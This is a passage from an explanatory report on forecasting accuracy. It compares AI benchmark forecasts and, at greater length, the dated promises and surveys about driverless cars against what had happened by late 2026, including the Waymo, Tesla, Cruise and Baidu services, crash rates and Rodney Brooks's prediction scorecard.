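| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's new o3 model raised three of these starting scores, including SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after its release. Some forecasters therefore had a much easier task than it appears from the table. The respondents were also unusual, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they still underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Epoch AI suggests that some ignored the trend and others expected AI firms to be reluctant to report high scores on hacking.

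For software repair, by contrast, both the survey and the scenario *AI 2027* forecast too much progress. *AI 2027* predicted a best score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both forecasts assumed that scores would keep rising quickly towards the maximum. The group that ran the survey repeated it for 2026, and the results are not yet due.

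Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has scored her own predictions for 2026. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in August that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, and AI systems had solved every problem at that summer's Olympiad. Video and practical organisation were about on schedule. She had found no convincing example of a coherent four-minute film made from one paragraph of instructions, and it was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party. Cotra used AI models to help with the scoring, and several of her verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task.

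### Average scores and reliable recognition

The idea that forecasters underestimate progress on fixed tests fits the early contests well, but most of the large errors were in mathematics and exam questions. The errors on recognition were small. The video forecast was 2.3 points too low. On a Metaculus question about dividing photographs into labelled regions, the crowd expected a score of about 59% by June 2021, and the best was 60.5%. Machine error rates on ImageNet and telephone speech fell much more sharply, but without recorded forecasts, this shows only that a trend line would have failed.

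Images altered by an attacker are an exception to the pattern, because forecasters were too optimistic even though the test was fixed. Published defences passed the forecast score of 70.4% in early 2023, soon after the forecast date. By the middle of 2024 the best defence scored about 74%, whereas programs had long classified more than 99% of the unaltered images correctly. The test is more like camouflage than ImageNet because someone chooses the hardest version of each image, so a high average on ordinary images does not help much.

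A system may also need to improve far more to be reliable than a chart of average scores suggests. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts errors tenfold and adds nine points to the score. The next tenfold cut, to 99.9%, adds only 0.9 points, which barely shows on the chart. At 99.9%, a system that has to make a thousand correct decisions in a row would still fail more than half the time if its errors were independent. A forecaster who sees a score of 97% may think the problem is almost solved, although a vehicle or weapon may need several more tenfold cuts in errors.

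DARPA's vision goals support the claim that forecasts for open conditions are too optimistic better than the forecasts of voice searches do, because the voice forecasts failed partly because many people preferred to type. The clearest exceptions to the claim are Maven's first deployment and the Ukrainian forecast of an 80% hit rate. In both cases, people did what the machine could not do reliably. Analysts checked Maven's labels, and Ukrainian pilots chose the target before the software took over.

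## Carmakers' and technology firms' dates for driverless cars

Between 2012 and 2019, most of the large carmakers and several technology firms named a year by which cars would drive themselves, often 2020 or 2021. At the end of 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in parts of more than a dozen American cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, provides most of those rides. Of the carmakers that made the best-known promises, only Tesla provides any.

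### Fifteen dated statements

Most of the announcements in this table didn't name an SAE level, so the level listed is usually inferred from the wording. Errors are in calendar years. If the forecast technology has not arrived, the error is counted up to 2026.

| Said | Who and where | Claim | Promised for | SAE level implied | Outcome and error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google, at the signing of a Californian law | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | 4 | Driverless rides for the public in October 2020: +3 |
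| Aug 2013 | Nissan, press release | Several commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" models | 2020 | 3–4 | Not yet: at least +6 |
| Dec 2013 | Volvo Cars, press release | 100 self-driving cars with ordinary customers on chosen roads around Gothenburg | 2017 | 3–4 | Not yet: at least +9 |
| Dec 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla, interview with Fortune | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | 2017 | 5 | Not yet: at least +9 |
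| July 2016 | BMW, Intel and Mobileye, joint announcement | Highly and fully automated cars in series production | 2021 | 3–5 | Level 3 in motorway jams in 2024: +3. Level 4 not yet: at least +5 |
| Aug 2016 | Ford, press release | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service | 2021 | 4 (stated) | Not yet: at least +5 |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, president of Lyft, in an essay | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | 2021 | 4 | Not yet: at least +5 |
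| Oct 2016 | Musk, call with reporters | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch on the controls | 2017 | Demonstration | Tesla never staged it; an owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast trip in late 2025: +8 |
| Apr 2017 | Baidu, press release | Full autonomy on motorways and open city roads | 2020 | 4 | Paid driverless taxis in parts of two cities in August 2022: +2 |
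| Nov 2017 | General Motors, presentation to investors | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | 4 | First paid driverless rides in June 2022: +3. Never at scale |
| Mar 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover, joint announcement | Up to 20,000 cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | 4 | Not yet: at least +4 |
| Apr 2019 | Musk, investor event | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | 4–5 | Not yet: at least +6 |
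| July 2021 | Aurora, a truck developer, to investors | Driverless trucks in commercial service | Late 2023 | 4 | April 2025: +2 |
| Jan 2025 | Musk, earnings call | Paid rides in Austin without supervision | June 2025 | 4 | First rides without an employee on board in January 2026: +1 |
| Oct 2025 | Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of Waymo, at a conference | A million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | 4 | Open |

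Fourteen of these dates have passed, and all fourteen were too early. The two most recent had the shortest delays, about 16 months for Aurora and about seven for Tesla. Neither counts as a hit under the 30% rule, which allows an error of about nine months for Aurora and about six weeks for Tesla.

These are prominent statements, not a random sample, and failed promises get more press coverage than cautious ones. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industry was close to level 5. His remark has remained true for almost ten years. In 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, expected driverless cars to take decades to become widespread and to always have some limits. It is too early to judge the first prediction, but the second has been right so far.

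Companies' dates were more accurate for starting a driverless service than for running one at scale. Google, Baidu, General Motors, Aurora and Tesla each reached some kind of driverless service one to three years after its target date. The promises of a million trips a day, a million robotaxis and a majority of Lyft's rides in driverless cars are all at least four years overdue, and none is close to being met. Waymo's reported 500,000 paid rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million trips a day in its announcement with Jaguar Land Rover.

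BMW, Ford and Lyft made their statements within twelve weeks of each other in 2016, and all three named 2021. Carmakers need roughly five years to develop a new model, which could explain BMW's and Ford's choice of date, but Lyft did not build cars. The firms may have been matching each other's dates, in which case the three announcements provided little more information than one.

Musk repeatedly predicted that autonomy was about one or two years away, moving the date each time. He promised complete autonomy for 2017, then expected a million robotaxis in 2020. In January 2022 he said he would be shocked if Tesla's cars did not become safer than human drivers that year, and in July 2025 he expected the robotaxi service to reach half of the US population by the end of the year. Anyone who had added two years to each of his dates would still have been too early until 2026. His forecast for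 Austin was much better, probably because it concerned a few cars in one city a few months later.

### The roadmaps of the European industry

Carmakers also published dates jointly, in roadmaps from the European Road Transport Research Advisory Council (ERTRAC), where companies, researchers and public authorities plan research together. People from BMW, Volvo Group and Bosch helped lead its working group on automated driving, so the roadmaps are not an independent check on the companies' own dates.

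ERTRAC's *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015) sets out paths for cars, trucks and urban vehicles up to 2030. Its truck chart includes a level 5 truck, but the text gives only "a rough time estimation" for it. ERTRAC did not estimate how likely any of the paths was. Two later editions, the *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) and the *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2022), changed the time scale and the claims.

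| | 2015 edition | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a date refers to | Deployment | Readiness of the technology, at TRL 7–9 | An agenda for 2030, an outlook for 2040 and a vision for 2050 |
| End of the time scale | 2030 | 2030, with an open-ended column after it | 2050 |
| Level 3 cars | Motorway jams up to 60 km/h, without asking the driver to take over; motorways up to 130 km/h | The same speeds, but the jam system may ask the driver to take over | Arranged by type of road instead of by level |
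| Level 4 cars | Motorways and parking garages | Motorways, plus towns and suburbs | The same |
| Level 5 cars | "Rough time estimation" | Still rough; the technology for country roads is "not yet foreseeable" | The same |

The change in what a date refers to matters more than the extra column. A level 4 date in the 2015 edition described a system in use, but the same date in the 2019 edition could be met by a successful trial, because TRL 7 requires only a working prototype. This would have made the forecast easier to fulfil even if ERTRAC had left every bar on the chart where it was. By June 2024, *ERTRAC Roadmap on CCAM*, a presentation by Gräter, Rosenquist and colleagues (2024), was about large-scale demonstration.

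Products have fallen short of the 2015 descriptions. Honda leased 100 cars with a level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan from March 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with a system that worked at up to 60 km/h. It later raised the limit to 95 km/h, but left the system out of its revised S-Class in early 2026. In the 2019 edition, ERTRAC described a level 4 motorway car whose driver could sleep, but no carmaker sells one in Europe.

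In 2019 ERTRAC also expected passenger cars, which it called the "main driver" of development, to progress level by level. Instead, Waymo opened a level 4 taxi service to the public in Arizona five months before Honda leased its first level 3 car. A taxi operator can choose its streets, maintain the sensors every night and spread the cost over many passengers, while a carmaker has to sell a car that its owner may take anywhere. ERTRAC did include small driverless shuttles for towns, but on a separate path.

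The 2015 edition also lists government plans, several of them for 2020. The French plan aimed to put autonomous cars on the market before 2020. It was led by Carlos Ghosn, the head of Renault and Nissan, which had set themselves almost the same date. Japan wanted highly automated driving on its motorways and planned to demonstrate it at the Tokyo Olympics. At the Paralympics, held a year late in 2021, a self-driving Toyota bus with two operators on board hit a visually impaired competitor in the athletes' village, and Toyota suspended the service for several days.

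### The withdrawals

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee at the wheel was looking at a phone. Companies became more careful about dates over the following years. Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, admitted in April 2019 that the industry had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. That July, General Motors postponed the launch it had planned for 2019 and didn't name a new year. Uber gave up its self-driving division in 2020, and Lyft sold its own in 2021, less than five years after Zimmer's essay.

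Ford had relied on Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up in which Volkswagen also invested, to meet its 2021 promise. In May 2022 Argo began testing cars in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel. Five months later its owners closed it, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, who had succeeded Hackett, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself.

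Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, got further, charging for driverless rides in San Francisco from June 2022 and winning permission in August 2023 to do so around the clock. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles and had not at first shown officials the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding after spending more than $10 billion.

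Some truck developers gave up too. Waymo shelved its truck programme in July 2023 to concentrate on taxis. TuSimple, which had run a truck with nobody on board on public roads in Arizona in 2021, left the American market at the end of 2023.

The closures of Cruise and Argo are better evidence of what their owners were willing to spend than of how far off driverless taxis were. Cruise lost its permits because of one crash and how its managers handled the aftermath, whereas Argo closed without a comparable accident. Waymo's service was about to grow tenfold, so observers who took the closures as evidence that driverless taxis were decades away would have been far too pessimistic.

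### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, reported more than 500,000 earlier in 2026, and operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

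*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) points out that Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its vehicles. California's regulator provides the best outside count of its rides. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. It also reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles, so mileage is a poor measure of how useful the service is.

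Service areas can also shrink. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere until it had dealt with the safety problems (L.A. Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026).

Tesla's figures are the hardest to interpret. Its service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and it gave the first rides without one in January 2026. The Austin fleet as a whole did not appear to run unsupervised until August, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In November Tesla offered rides around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) lists the San Francisco area as still supervised.

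On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles and Waymo had 1,321 (Teslarati, *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). But a registered car is not necessarily in service. By 26 November, the register included 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat model without a steering wheel or pedals, and riders had spotted 518 of them on the road (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). Riders will have missed some, so the number in use is somewhere between the two figures. The Cybercab took its first public passengers in Austin in September. It arrived in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

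Tesla's mileage figures have the same ambiguity. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the fleet had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September. In December the company claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included supervised driving or tests before the paid service began.

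Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds a taxi with no steering wheel. American safety rules assume that a car has a driver's controls, so the company gave free rides until it obtained an exemption. The exemption allows up to 2,500 cars a year, according to Popa (2026) in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*. Zoox has charged since 10 August 2026, according to Cadena 3's *Zoox de Amazon amplía su servicio de robotaxis al aeropuerto*. It has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas. In Santa Monica, where it started in November, only employees and their friends and families can ride.

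Baidu's Apollo Go service operates or tests in 30 cities. The number includes London, where it is still testing, and cities with paid driverless rides, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's 15 markets. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the third quarter of 2026 and more than 390 million in total by the end of October. Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet during the quarter. It had reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, similar to Waymo's rate at the time.

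Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. It introduced a second generation of trucks in July 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the firm fitting them out wanted to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Quality checks and late deliveries of components then slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) describes a new competing service in Texas from Volvo and its partners.

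### Published crash rates

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77, which makes its own 82% lower. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. The largest reduction in injury crashes is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles that injured someone, compared with about 404 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

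Waymo's researchers estimate human drivers' crash rate from police records in the areas where its taxis work. They add an allowance for unreported injury crashes and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. For Waymo's own rate, they use the crashes the company has to report to the federal regulator, whoever was at fault.

The allowance is an estimate made by Waymo employees. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. But the difference is so large that these objections probably only reduce it. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo employees, reached a similar result from liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have produced. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to compare death rates. A good average can also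 hide problems on one type of road, as California's freeway ban shows.

No other operator has comparable evidence. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, claimed in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). That ratio means little unless we know which crashes Baidu counts and which human drivers it uses for comparison. Tesla has not driven far enough without supervision to provide such evidence. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses, human drivers would have had about four injury crashes over the distance of Tesla's first million unsupervised miles, and chance alone could easily halve or double that number. The federal regulator opened an investigation after Tesla launched the Cybercab in September.

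### "Driverless taxis by 2020"

Many firms' promises amounted to driverless taxis by 2020. Whether that forecast came true depends on which of three things it meant.

The first reading is that a member of the public would be able to take a taxi with no driver somewhere by the end of 2020. This came true on 8 October 2020, twelve weeks before the deadline, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. Its taxi service had started in December 2018, but with an employee at the wheel of most cars.

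On the second reading, the forecast means that residents of most large cities could take a driverless car, so its accuracy depends on which cities are counted. Seven of the ten most populous cities in the United States now have a public driverless service in at least part of the city. Waymo operates in Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas, and Tesla operates in Fort Worth. New York, Chicago and Philadelphia have no such service. The number of cities served reached a majority only in 2026, an error of +6 years. If the list covers the world's large cities, the forecast is still unfulfilled, since Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

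The third reading requires a taxi that goes anywhere a human driver would, without remote assistance. Nobody offers this or has set a firm date for it.

| Reading | Came true | Error in years | Horizon needed for a hit under the 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first public service | October 2020 | 0 | Any |
| Most of the ten largest US cities | 2026 | +6 | At least 20 years |
| Most large cities in the world | Not yet | At least +6 | More than 20 years |
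| Anywhere, without remote assistance | Not yet | At least +6 | More than 20 years |

Nearly all the firms made their promises less than ten years ahead, so only the first reading would give them a hit.

### Whether the firms changed the claim

Critics argue that the industry reached its goal partly by changing what counts as a self-driving car. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who keeps a public score of technology predictions, wrote in January 2025 that the term once meant a car that would go wherever its passengers told it to, with no further human input. In his view, the name is now used for a different product, a taxi that works in selected districts with people standing by to help.

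Some of the firms lowered their claims. Nissan announced "Autonomous Drive" cars in 2013 but went on to sell cars with a driver-assistance system. Volvo's first customers in the Gothenburg project received cars they had to supervise. Tesla sold an option called Full Self-Driving for years before adding "Supervised" to its name in 2024.

Other firms stated the limits of their planned vehicles from the start. Ford's 2016 announcement specified level 4 and a ride service, and General Motors promised taxis for dense cities. Both failed to deliver what they had described, but neither had promised a car that could drive anywhere. The charge of redefining the goal therefore fits Musk, who promised complete autonomy, better than it fits the taxi developers, though journalists and investors often treated all the announcements as the same promise.

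Remote assistance is harder to judge because the early announcements hardly mentioned it. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote help for 2–4% of the time. The two figures are compatible, because a car that averages 10 mph takes 15 to 30 minutes to travel 2.5 to 5 miles. If it received help for 3% of that time, each session would last roughly 30 to 55 seconds.

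Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time to assist its fleet of some 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles. About half of them worked in the Philippines. Waymo's main reply to its critics is that these people answer questions and do not drive. When a street is blocked, a car's software may send them a question about whether to turn around, but it still controls the steering and brakes and can reject their advice. Such a car is still at level 4 under the SAE standard.

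If one person can look after 43 cars, remote staff are clearly not driving them secretly, but the cars still depend on staff in some situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as designed, but some also sent staff requests for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff could not answer them quickly enough, and stopped cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. An average of one assistant for 43 cars may be enough on a normal day but is far too few when many cars need help at once.

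The firms' reply supports the claim that a taxi has no driver, and it is reasonable to credit Waymo with its 2020 date even though someone could advise the car by radio. But the reply doesn't justify claims that cars would manage everywhere on their own. Progress towards that goal could be measured by how many miles a car drives between requests for help, a figure that operators have mostly kept private.

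## Surveys, tournaments and individual forecasters on driverless cars

Every date companies gave for driverless cars that has passed was too early, and most of the people who named those dates had cars, software or shares to sell. Over the same years, researchers polled engineers, market analysts published sales forecasts, amateurs competed in forecasting tournaments, and a few individuals wrote down dates or bet money on them. If the wish to sell was the main cause of the companies' errors, these other forecasters should have been far more accurate. Some were, but members of the public, who had nothing to sell, were among the most optimistic.

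### Polls of engineers and the public

In 2014 Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan-Dearborn asked three groups when automated vehicles would reach the market: first a Delphi panel of 20 specialists, then 250 people at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco and 151 at the SAE Convergence conference. The median answer in all three groups was 2025 for cars that drive themselves through cities and 2030 for full automation (Underwood, *Future of Automated Vehicles*, 2015). The University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) covers what most of the panel expected sooner.

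| Step | Expected by | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated shuttles in pedestrian areas | 2018 | On sale by then, usually running with an attendant on board | About 0, if an attendant is acceptable |
| Freeway driving with no human as backup | 2020 | No such car on sale; Waymo's taxis began freeway trips for some riders in 2025 | Taxi: +5. Car on sale: at least +6 |
| City driving with no human as backup | 2025 | Driverless taxis in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020; no such car on sale | Taxi: −5. Car on sale: at least +1 |
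| Full automation | 2030 | Not yet | Open |

The respondents were wrong mainly about the order. Like ERTRAC's planners, they expected self-driving cars that people could buy to come first and driverless taxis to come last. The taxis arrived five years earlier than they had expected, but a car that lets its owner sleep on the freeway, which they had expected by now, is still not available.

These people were not very independent of the carmakers. Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* describes his panel as engineers and researchers mostly from the car industry. It warns that they agreed much less about city driving and full automation than about freeways. Several carmakers had also announced highway systems for 2018–2020, so the experts' date for freeways partly repeats the industry's. Both conference audiences ranked legal liability as the hardest obstacle to a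 level 5 car, and the symposium audience also ranked regulation and cost ahead of technology. Twelve years later, nobody has built a level 5 car, so regulators have not had one to rule on.

The public expected even faster progress. Between June 2014 and January 2019, 18,970 people in 128 countries answered the online surveys reported in Bazilinskyy's *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* Their median estimate for when most cars in their own country would be able to drive fully automatically was 2030, the year in which Underwood's engineers expected the first fully automated vehicle to go on sale. Cars on American roads are more than 12 years old on average, so most of those in use in 2030 have already left the factory without this ability. With four years left, the forecast has therefore all but failed in the United States. People became more cautious over time, as fewer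 respondents to the later surveys expected most cars to be automatic by 2020.

### McKinsey's moving dates

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry every two years since 2021, so its results show how their expectations moved. For McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* it questioned 75 executives at carmakers, suppliers, software firms and start-ups. It repeated the exercise in 2023 for McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* and most recently in 2025 for McKinsey's *Where to next?*

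| Use | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 highway driving in private cars | 2024 or 2025 | – | – |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | – | 2030 | 2032 |
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2028–2031 | 2032 |

The 2023 column has two years for robotaxis because McKinsey wrote "by 2030" at the time but 2029 when it later compared the surveys.

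Between 2021 and 2023, the industry's expected dates slipped by two to three years on average. Two years had passed, so its goals seemed no closer than before, and perhaps further away. By 2025 the dates had slipped by another one to two years, so the expected wait had begun to shorten a little. In 2021 the industry expected robotaxis at scale to be at least five years away, and in 2025 it still expected them to be about five years away.

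The forecast date for highway driving in private cars has passed, and no carmaker sells a level 4 car. The robotaxi dates are harder to score, because "2026 or later" has no upper limit and McKinsey doesn't define "large scale" by a number of cars or rides. If Waymo's half a million paid rides a week count as large scale, the industry's latest date of 2030 was too pessimistic.

In the 2021 survey, executives at start-ups, which depended on investors' belief in the technology, expected highway driving sooner than those at established firms. This is consistent with sellers being more optimistic, though people who think a technology is close are also more likely to join a start-up. By 2025, respondents as a whole had become more doubtful about the product itself. The share who expected the mass market for private cars to move to level 3 or higher fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, when 49%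 thought it would settle on better driver assistance by 2035.

### Market forecasts

Carmakers and their suppliers buy sales forecasts from market research firms and use them to decide what to build. In January 2014 one of these firms, IHS, forecast worldwide sales of about 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025. In 2016 it raised its forecast for 2025 to nearly 600,000, and in 2018 to nearly a million.

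No carmaker sold the public a level 4 car in 2025, and taxi operators probably added fewer than 10,000 driverless vehicles to their fleets. The 2014 forecast was therefore at least 23 times too high, and the 2018 forecast at least 100 times too high. The later forecast was less accurate, although forecasts normally improve as the date approaches. Most of the big carmakers announced their dates for driverless cars between the two forecasts, and an analyst who adds up manufacturers' plans will reproduce any optimism in them.

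Business Insider's research arm predicted in 2015 that ten million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. Its analysts counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver. Carmakers had probably sold more than ten million such cars by the end of 2020, so the forecast may well have been accurate by that definition. The number of cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat was at most in the hundreds.

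Forecasters of this kind have since become more cautious. The World Economic Forum (2025) acknowledged that predictions about driverless vehicles had tended to be too optimistic, and the consultancy BCG expects robotaxis to spread gradually because entering each new city takes time and money.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research, ran two public tournaments on new vehicle technology with Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Anyone could enter, give a probability for each question and change it as often as they liked. The organisers ranked entrants by accuracy, so entrants gained nothing from optimism.

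Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017) describe the first tournament in *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge*. It ended on 1 January 2017, attracted 1,530 people and had 13 questions, four on autonomous vehicles and nine on electric vehicles. The second ran from July 2017 to August 2018, with nearly 1,600 people and 17 questions, eight of them on autonomous vehicles. In their report on the second tournament, Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde trace how the crowd's forecasts changed.

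| Question | Crowd's early view | Later view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a US state pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles on its roads by the end of 2016? | Unlikely, for almost six weeks | Likely | Yes, in September |
| When will Tesla's software be able to take a highway exit? | Not before 2017 | Before November 2016 | September 2016 |
| Will Google announce public testing of its cars before 2017? | 30–50% | Falling steadily | No; announced in April 2017 |
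| Will General Motors test a car in New York City by April 2018? | 70% | 35% in January, then towards 0% | No |
| How many autonomous-vehicle accidents will California record in the first half of 2018? | Fewer than 10 (up to 90% sure) | 10–29 | 26 |
| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public by July 2018? | 75% | 15% | Yes, according to the organisers |

The crowd was too pessimistic at first about the state law and Tesla's software, and too optimistic about General Motors and the number of accidents. In the second tournament, it leaned towards optimism on six of the eight questions about autonomous vehicles for the first half of the time each was open. It usually corrected itself as news arrived. For example, it changed its forecast on Tesla's software when Elon Musk announced that the update was a week or two away. Updating on news in this way is useful, but it is a different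 skill from predicting a decade ahead when driverless taxis will arrive.

The crowd's score on the Waymo question depended on the resolution criteria. The organisers had stated that Waymo's Early Rider programme, whose members the company had selected, would count as a service open to the public. They also allowed an employee in the car, as long as he was not in the driver's seat. On those terms they resolved the question as "yes" in March 2018, when the crowd's forecast was 15%. This gives a Brier score of 0.72, the crowd's worst on autonomous vehicles. Waymo did not let the general public ride without a driver until October 2020. If the organisers had required that, the same forecast would have scored 0.02, one of the crowd's best scores on the subject.

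### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most of the dates are marked "no earlier than", meaning he predicted that the event would not happen before then. Twelve of the predictions concern driverless cars. Their score depends on whether a car that sometimes gets advice from a remote worker counts as driverless.

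| Prediction | No earlier than | If remote help disqualifies a car | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | Correct | Correct |
| Such a lane with faster, closely spaced cars that communicate | 2024 | Correct | Correct |
| Taxis with fixed stops and limited hours in one major US city | 2021 | Correct | Debatable: October 2020, in the Phoenix suburbs |
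| Such taxis in ten major US cities, with the cars also used by drivers | 2025 | Correct | Correct: ten cities in 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly correct | Almost certainly correct |
| Delivery vehicles in a small part of a major US city | 2023 | Correct | Debatable: Nuro began in Houston in 2021 |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Correct | Correct |
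| Taxis to and from any address in part of a major US city | 2032 | Open | Pessimistic error of 8 years: San Francisco, 2024 |
| Taxis on every street of Greenwich Village and of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open | Open |
| A city closes an area to parking and human drivers | 2027, but by 2031 | First date correct, second open | The same |
| Most US cities do so in most of their downtown | 2045 | Open | Open |
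| A car applies a solution to the "trolley problem", a choice of whom to harm, in a real accident | 2050 | Open | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions about cars, space travel and robots held up well, and that overall he was "a little too optimistic". On cars, he thinks he was too hopeful that cities would ban human drivers and that owners would send their cars out as taxis. He blames the second mistake on believing Musk's promises.

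Brooks writes that the San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later, but he does not count his forecast as wrong because people still help the cars. Besides using remote staff, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases.

Some readers find this too convenient. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion, one complained that Brooks had set criteria so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet them, and another suggested that he post his predictions on an independent forecasting site. A year later, a reader in *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused him of "rules lawyering" over predictions that had been clear.

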